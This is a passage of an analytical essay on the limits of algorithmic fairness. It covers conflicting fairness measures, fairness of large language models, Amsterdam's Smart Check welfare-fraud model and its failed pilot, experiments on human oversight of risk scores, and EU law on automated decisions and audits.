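If both error rates are equal across groups but the share of people with the outcome (p) differs, the model can select the same share of each group only if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate. It is then as likely to select people without the outcome as people with it, so it does no better than a lottery. The two papers agree on the mathematics but disagree about what to call possible.

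Some philosophers and computer scientists reply instead that the conflict does not matter much because some of the measures are poor tests of fairness. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* surveys both sides. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that error rates depend on people who are far from the decision threshold. For example, a court might detain everyone whose risk of reoffending is at least 50%, and so mistakenly detain 10 of the 100 people in one group who would not reoffend. If 100 more people with a risk of 80% join that group, the court will also detain the 20 of them who would not reoffend, and the group's false positive rate will rise from 10% to 25% although the rule has not changed. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of these measures that bears on fairness.

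However, Chouldechova shows that unequal error rates do more harm to the disadvantaged group if a high-risk label hurts the person who gets it. Hellman argues that calibration is about whether beliefs are accurate, whereas fairness is about how people act on them. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which shows how a decision-maker weighs the two errors. In the table, that ratio is 1 for group A. For group B, it is 4 under the first model and 1 under the second. The model with equal precision is therefore fairer by Hellman's measure, even though she rejects calibration as a measure of fairness.

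Buyl and De Bie's claim survives the first two replies fairly well. Bell and colleagues show that the conflict may be small where base rates are close, but someone still has to choose the measures and the margin. *Maximal Fairness* lists compatible measures but gives no reason to prefer one option over another. The third reply is a stronger objection. Buyl and De Bie write that the impossibility results rule out a single definition that works in all cases, but this does not follow. The theorems prove that several measures cannot all hold together, and one of them could still be correct everywhere. If Hedden is right, one of the conflicting measures is a genuine requirement of fairness and the others are irrelevant to it.

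The lack of agreement about fairness is better support for the claim. Buyl and De Bie cite studies in which people did not reach a consensus on algorithmic fairness and tended to judge a system by whether it had favoured them personally. Corbett-Davies and Goel also consider calibration usually necessary for fairness but not sufficient. For now an organisation has to pick a definition and defend it, as the city of Amsterdam did for a model that screened welfare applications.

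### Moving a solution to a new setting

Making a model fair involves choosing groups, choosing a statistic and fitting a correction to particular data, and all three can be wrong elsewhere. An amount added to women's scores to correct for one university's undervaluing of women would create a gap at a university that does not undervalue them. The harm an error does also depends on the setting. Bell and colleagues describe a school that predicts which pupils will fail so that it can offer them tutoring. A pupil wrongly flagged there gets some unnecessary lessons, and the school should worry more about the pupils it misses. In a bail hearing, a defendant wrongly flagged may go to jail. Two models with identical error rates could therefore need different corrections.

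Buyl and De Bie conclude that fairness tools need to be flexible, but doubt that engineers can get this flexibility by choosing from "a zoo of portable fairness solutions". Toolkits such as AIF360, Aequitas and Fairlearn offer ready-made measures, charts and corrections. Practitioners found them useful for learning about AI fairness but hard to adapt to their own models and problems. Regoli and colleagues, most of whom work at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, also consider such toolkits immature and inconsistent.

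*FairCompass* (2023) uses a decision tree of questions to help practitioners choose a definition of fairness. Its developers admit that the tree may not fit specific applications and warn against assuming that its answer is always correct. Such a tree can at least make people state their assumptions, and standard information sheets such as BiMi Sheets can record them for the next user.

### General-purpose language models

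Large language models (LLMs) lack the single task and known population of the prototypical system. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that this makes a generally fair LLM unattainable. An engineer can compare error rates among the defendants in one county, but there is no equivalent population for a model that learned from a vast collection of text and answers questions from people all over the world.

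The many uses also differ in which traits a model should consider. A bank may want a model to ignore gender when assessing a loan, but the same model may need gender to edit an email about a dispute at work, or pregnancy status to answer a medical question. Removing every trait that could matter somewhere would leave too little information for most tasks. Deleting protected traits from the training text would not work either, because LLMs can infer an author's age, location and gender from writing style.

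Anthis and colleagues add that fairness does not "compose", meaning that a system built from fair models may be unfair. Suppose one model screens CVs and another scores interviews, and each passes half of the men and half of the women. If the two models pass the same men but choose among the women independently, half of the men pass both, but only a quarter of the women do. This matters for LLMs because developers often feed the output of one model into another.

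Despite its title, Anthis and colleagues' paper contains no impossibility proof, and they acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically. They also remark in passing that conflicting group measures cannot be satisfied at the same time in real settings, "even to an approximation", but Bell and colleagues' results contradict this. Their case that developers cannot adjust a model separately for each task depends partly on the training methods of the time. They suggest that LLMs might eventually follow a general instruction to apply whatever kind of fairness a situation requires, although a model that enforced fairness could repeat its own blind spots.

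The argument is strongest against certifying an LLM as fair for every use. An employer that uses an LLM to rank job applicants has a defined task and group of people, and can compare selection rates as it would for any other model. Anthis and colleagues recommend such context-specific tests, and want developers to share information about how people use their models so that outsiders can design the tests. A good result would apply only to that employer's use of the model, so a hospital using the same LLM would have to run its own test.

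## What happens in use: later bias, human decision-makers and misuse

A system can pass every fairness test its engineers set and still treat people unfairly once an organisation uses it. The engineers may have missed a bias, the people who receive the model's advice may add biases of their own, and the organisation may have picked whichever tests gave a good result.

### Biases that nobody measured

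Engineers can measure only the biases they have thought of. If a university never asks whether its applicants have children, it cannot find out that its model undervalues parents. Buyl and De Bie cite businesses that had tools for correcting bias but relied on hunches to find it, and a technology worker who said you know about fairness issues "if someone raises hell online". Checklists help people anticipate more biases, but they will still miss some.

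A bias can also appear after launch, because the people a model assesses change. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of tenants and 5% of homeowners for fraud. If half of the men and half of the women who apply are tenants, it wrongly flags 7.5% of each group. If the share of tenants among women later rises to 80%, the unchanged model will wrongly flag 9% of women and still 7.5% of men.

Buyl and De Bie therefore welcomed a duty in the draft AI Act to keep monitoring high-risk systems after their release. The duty remains, but providers now have more freedom in how they meet it. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

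### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to screen welfare applications shows that even careful engineers can miss problems. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over from caseworkers the job of deciding which applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

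Amsterdam was unusually open about the project. It gave journalists the model and ran tests for them on its own data. The results appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model used 15 details about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but did not directly use gender, nationality or age. It flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56.

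The engineers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, with a label for whether each case had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, so a caseworker's prejudice could count as a correct answer. The original model produced these results:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
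| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The non-Dutch figure is 29% higher than the Dutch one by this measure, but 70% higher by the false positive rate. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones had the "investigation-worthy" label. A smaller share of non-Dutch applicants therefore lacked the label, and the model wrongly flagged a much larger proportion of these applicants than of their Dutch counterparts.

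The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag someone without Dutch citizenship than a Dutch citizen, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one.

The engineers corrected this by reweighting the training data, a form of preprocessing. Among the cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the opposite. This weakened the link between a non-Western nationality and a suspicious application, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. They did not try to correct any other bias.

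### The pilot

In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The nationality bias had reversed, so the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas the original model had been biased against men. It led to more investigations and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. The city ended the pilot that November.

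The city anticipated bias by nationality and gender and measured both, but it did not foresee that a correction that worked on one year's applications would fail on the next year's. Its bias analysis also did not consider whether applicants had children, as a city spokesperson confirmed. Lighthouse Reports found that the original model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that the reweighting widened the gap.

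Lighthouse Reports describes weaknesses in this evidence. The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for the pilot. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the model greatly overestimated how many people needed investigation. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags but might not have prevented the reversal. Privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so they had to rely on totals that the city calculated for them. The city also could not reproduce its split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from its published ones by more than rounding could explain. The pilot also covered so few applications that chance may explain part of the change.

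After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city's analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse under the piloted model. The Pulitzer Center quotes Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, calling this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. Buyl and De Bie recommend measuring the fairness of the whole decision process. Amsterdam shows why, since anyone who looked only at the model would think that switching it off had removed the bias.

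### How a fair model can lead to unfair decisions

In most high-stakes settings, a person receives the model's advice and makes the final decision. Suppose a model recommends 50 out of 100 men and 50 out of 100 women for a job, so it satisfies statistical parity. If a manager rejects five of the recommended men and 20 of the recommended women, the company will hire 45% of the men and 30% of the women. The engineers could not prevent this by adjusting the model unless they guessed the manager's prejudice and biased the model the other way.

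The article's evidence for this limitation is an experiment on pre-trial release from *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019). Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read descriptions of 25 real American defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Some participants also saw an algorithm's risk score. The algorithm did not use race or gender, but the descriptions included both.

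Green and Chen measured how far the score moved people's estimates:

influence = (estimate with score − estimate without score) / (score − estimate without score)

If people who don't see the score estimate a risk of 30%, and people who see a score of 40% estimate 37%, the score's influence is 0.7, because 37% is 70% of the way from 30% to 40%. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its average influence was 25.9% higher for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). When the score was lower, its influence was about the same for both groups.

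Participants also predicted a higher risk than the algorithm did in 30.0% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22.0% of those about white defendants. However, race had no significant effect on these departures once Green and Chen controlled for other details, such as previous convictions. Black defendants had more previous convictions on average. The algorithm had already counted these, and participants seem to have counted them again. Race did independently affect how strongly a high score influenced participants.

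Buyl and De Bie slightly overstate the result. They describe participants as giving a final ruling, but participants only estimated risks. They also report that, on average, participants rated Black defendants' risk above the algorithm's score and white defendants' risk below it. The average difference was 2.4 percentage points for Black defendants but only 0.2 points for white defendants.

The score did make people more accurate. Their false positive rate was 17.7% without it and 14.8% with it, compared with 10.1% for the algorithm alone. The relative improvement was similar for Black and white defendants.

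The participants were also not judges, who are trained and whose decisions have consequences. Green and Chen cite a study of courts in Kentucky, where judges were required to consider risk scores starting in 2011. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its old level. The scores had no effect on racial disparities. The main problem in Kentucky was that judges mostly did not follow the tool's recommendations.

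Even a judge who estimates risk perfectly has to weigh it against other values, such as a defendant's liberty. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that a risk score can make people pay more attention to risk at the expense of those values, so better predictions may not lead to better decisions.

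### Professionals with a fair and a discriminatory AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy for a European Commission Joint Research Centre study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

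The researchers gave 474 of the professionals a "fair" AI, 477 a discriminatory one and 460 no AI. They told those with an AI which kind they had. The discriminatory AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| "Fair" AI | No clear bias | Still favoured Germans |
| Discriminatory AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

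The professionals followed both kinds of AI equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their own preferences influenced their choices just as much with an AI as without one. Human oversight did not stop the discriminatory AI from turning a preference for women into one for men.

"Fair" here means only that the AI ignored gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried the corrections in the AIF360 toolkit, but could not get satisfactory results for both traits at once. A model that ignores gender can still favour men through details such as income, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a model that satisfied group fairness. The decisions were also artificial, since banks do not normally choose borrowers in pairs.

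Still, the fair AI did remove the gender bias, so "limited power" describes a fair model better than no power at all. The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

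### The law on human involvement

European law nevertheless relies heavily on human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions, for example where a contract requires the decision or the person has explicitly consented. The Commission proposed loosening the ban in a wider revision of the GDPR. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, a draft compromise between the member states dropped that change.

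Article 22 can still apply when an employee signs off an automated result but relies almost entirely on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence. The European Union's Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, along with the duty to examine datasets for bias, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

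Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the awareness requirement will achieve much. It falls on the provider, although workplace conditions under the deployer's control also cause automation bias. It is also hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a machine may require knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and that ground truth is missing. The Act names no other psychological bias, although the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often rejected the AI's advice in favour of their own preferences.

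Human oversight may have other benefits, even if it corrects bias poorly. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, argue that it makes someone answerable for a decision and lets decisions take account of an individual's circumstances. For example, a teacher might learn that a failing pupil is caring for siblings and offer more time. They conclude that the AI Act supports these aims only partly, in particular because it contains too little about how organisations should arrange oversight.

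### Do people still make the decisions?

Buyl and De Bie think full automation is unrealistic in high-stakes settings because people do not trust machines to be accurate and fair enough. That claim is less certain in 2026, because organisations increasingly rely on automated decisions about benefits, recruitment and credit, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

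Many processes also keep a human in a role that matters little. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term from an earlier paper. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS also describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions and became significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

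Smart Check shows why counting the humans in a process is not enough. In *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, the city stated that there was no automated decision-making. One employee would check the flag, another would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit. But a wrongly flagged applicant could have been investigated before the third employee saw the case.

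So the premise is still largely true of who formally makes the decisions, but it doesn't reliably show who influences them. When people routinely accept a model's advice, its biases pass almost directly into their decisions, and making the model fairer will do more good than Buyl and De Bie's argument suggests. The argument is strongest when people often overrule the model.

### Choosing the tests to suit the result

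The last of the eight limitations concerns organisations that are careless or act in bad faith. Whoever chooses the proxy label, the groups and the definition of fairness can strongly influence whether a system appears to discriminate. Buyl and De Bie warn of "ethics-shopping", where a company promotes whichever interpretation of fairness best fits its business goals.

Amsterdam's figures show how easy this would be. A less scrupulous city could have defended the original model by reporting only the false discovery rate. The numbers would have been accurate, but the model would have seemed harder on the Dutch, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. Amsterdam considered this measure and rejected it because it revealed too little about the harm to vulnerable groups.

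The need for sensitive data also creates an opportunity for misuse. An organisation can justify collecting more information about disadvantaged people by saying it needs the data to protect them, and then use the data to watch them more closely. Article 4a of the AI Act limits such reuse, but the limits depend on enforcement.

Buyl and De Bie also argue that ethics boards and consultations change little if an organisation can ignore them without consequences. Amsterdam consulted a 15-member Participation Council, which included people on benefits, and dropped age and some other details from the model on its advice. But when the council concluded in March 2022 that the whole experiment should stop, the city went ahead. The council considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

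### What audits can expose

Outsiders can uncover many of these choices if they can test a system themselves. For Smart Check, Lighthouse Reports obtained counts of correct and incorrect predictions for eight demographic groupings, before and after the reweighting. Anyone can use these counts to calculate the measures that the city did not choose. The journalists used them to find the bias against parents and to show that the gap in the false discovery rate had grown. The city ran the tests on its own computers and released only totals. Lighthouse Reports suggests this arrangement as a model for auditing other public systems without exposing personal data.

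An audit of this kind requires cooperation, and the organisations with most to hide are the least likely to offer it. Amsterdam handed over its documents at once, but in other investigations the journalists fought for more than a year to get similar material. Rotterdam told them it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French benefits agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias. A legal duty can help. Since July 2023, for instance, New York City has banned employers from screening staff with AI unless they carry out a bias audit.

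Published information also has to be kept up to date. The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check was last changed in September 2025. It lists the model as out of use but still includes the city's claim, made before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Findings also need to reach someone who can act on them. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs in Amsterdam, had to explain the pilot to an elected council. He later told its members that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that some parties would rightly have criticised him for it.
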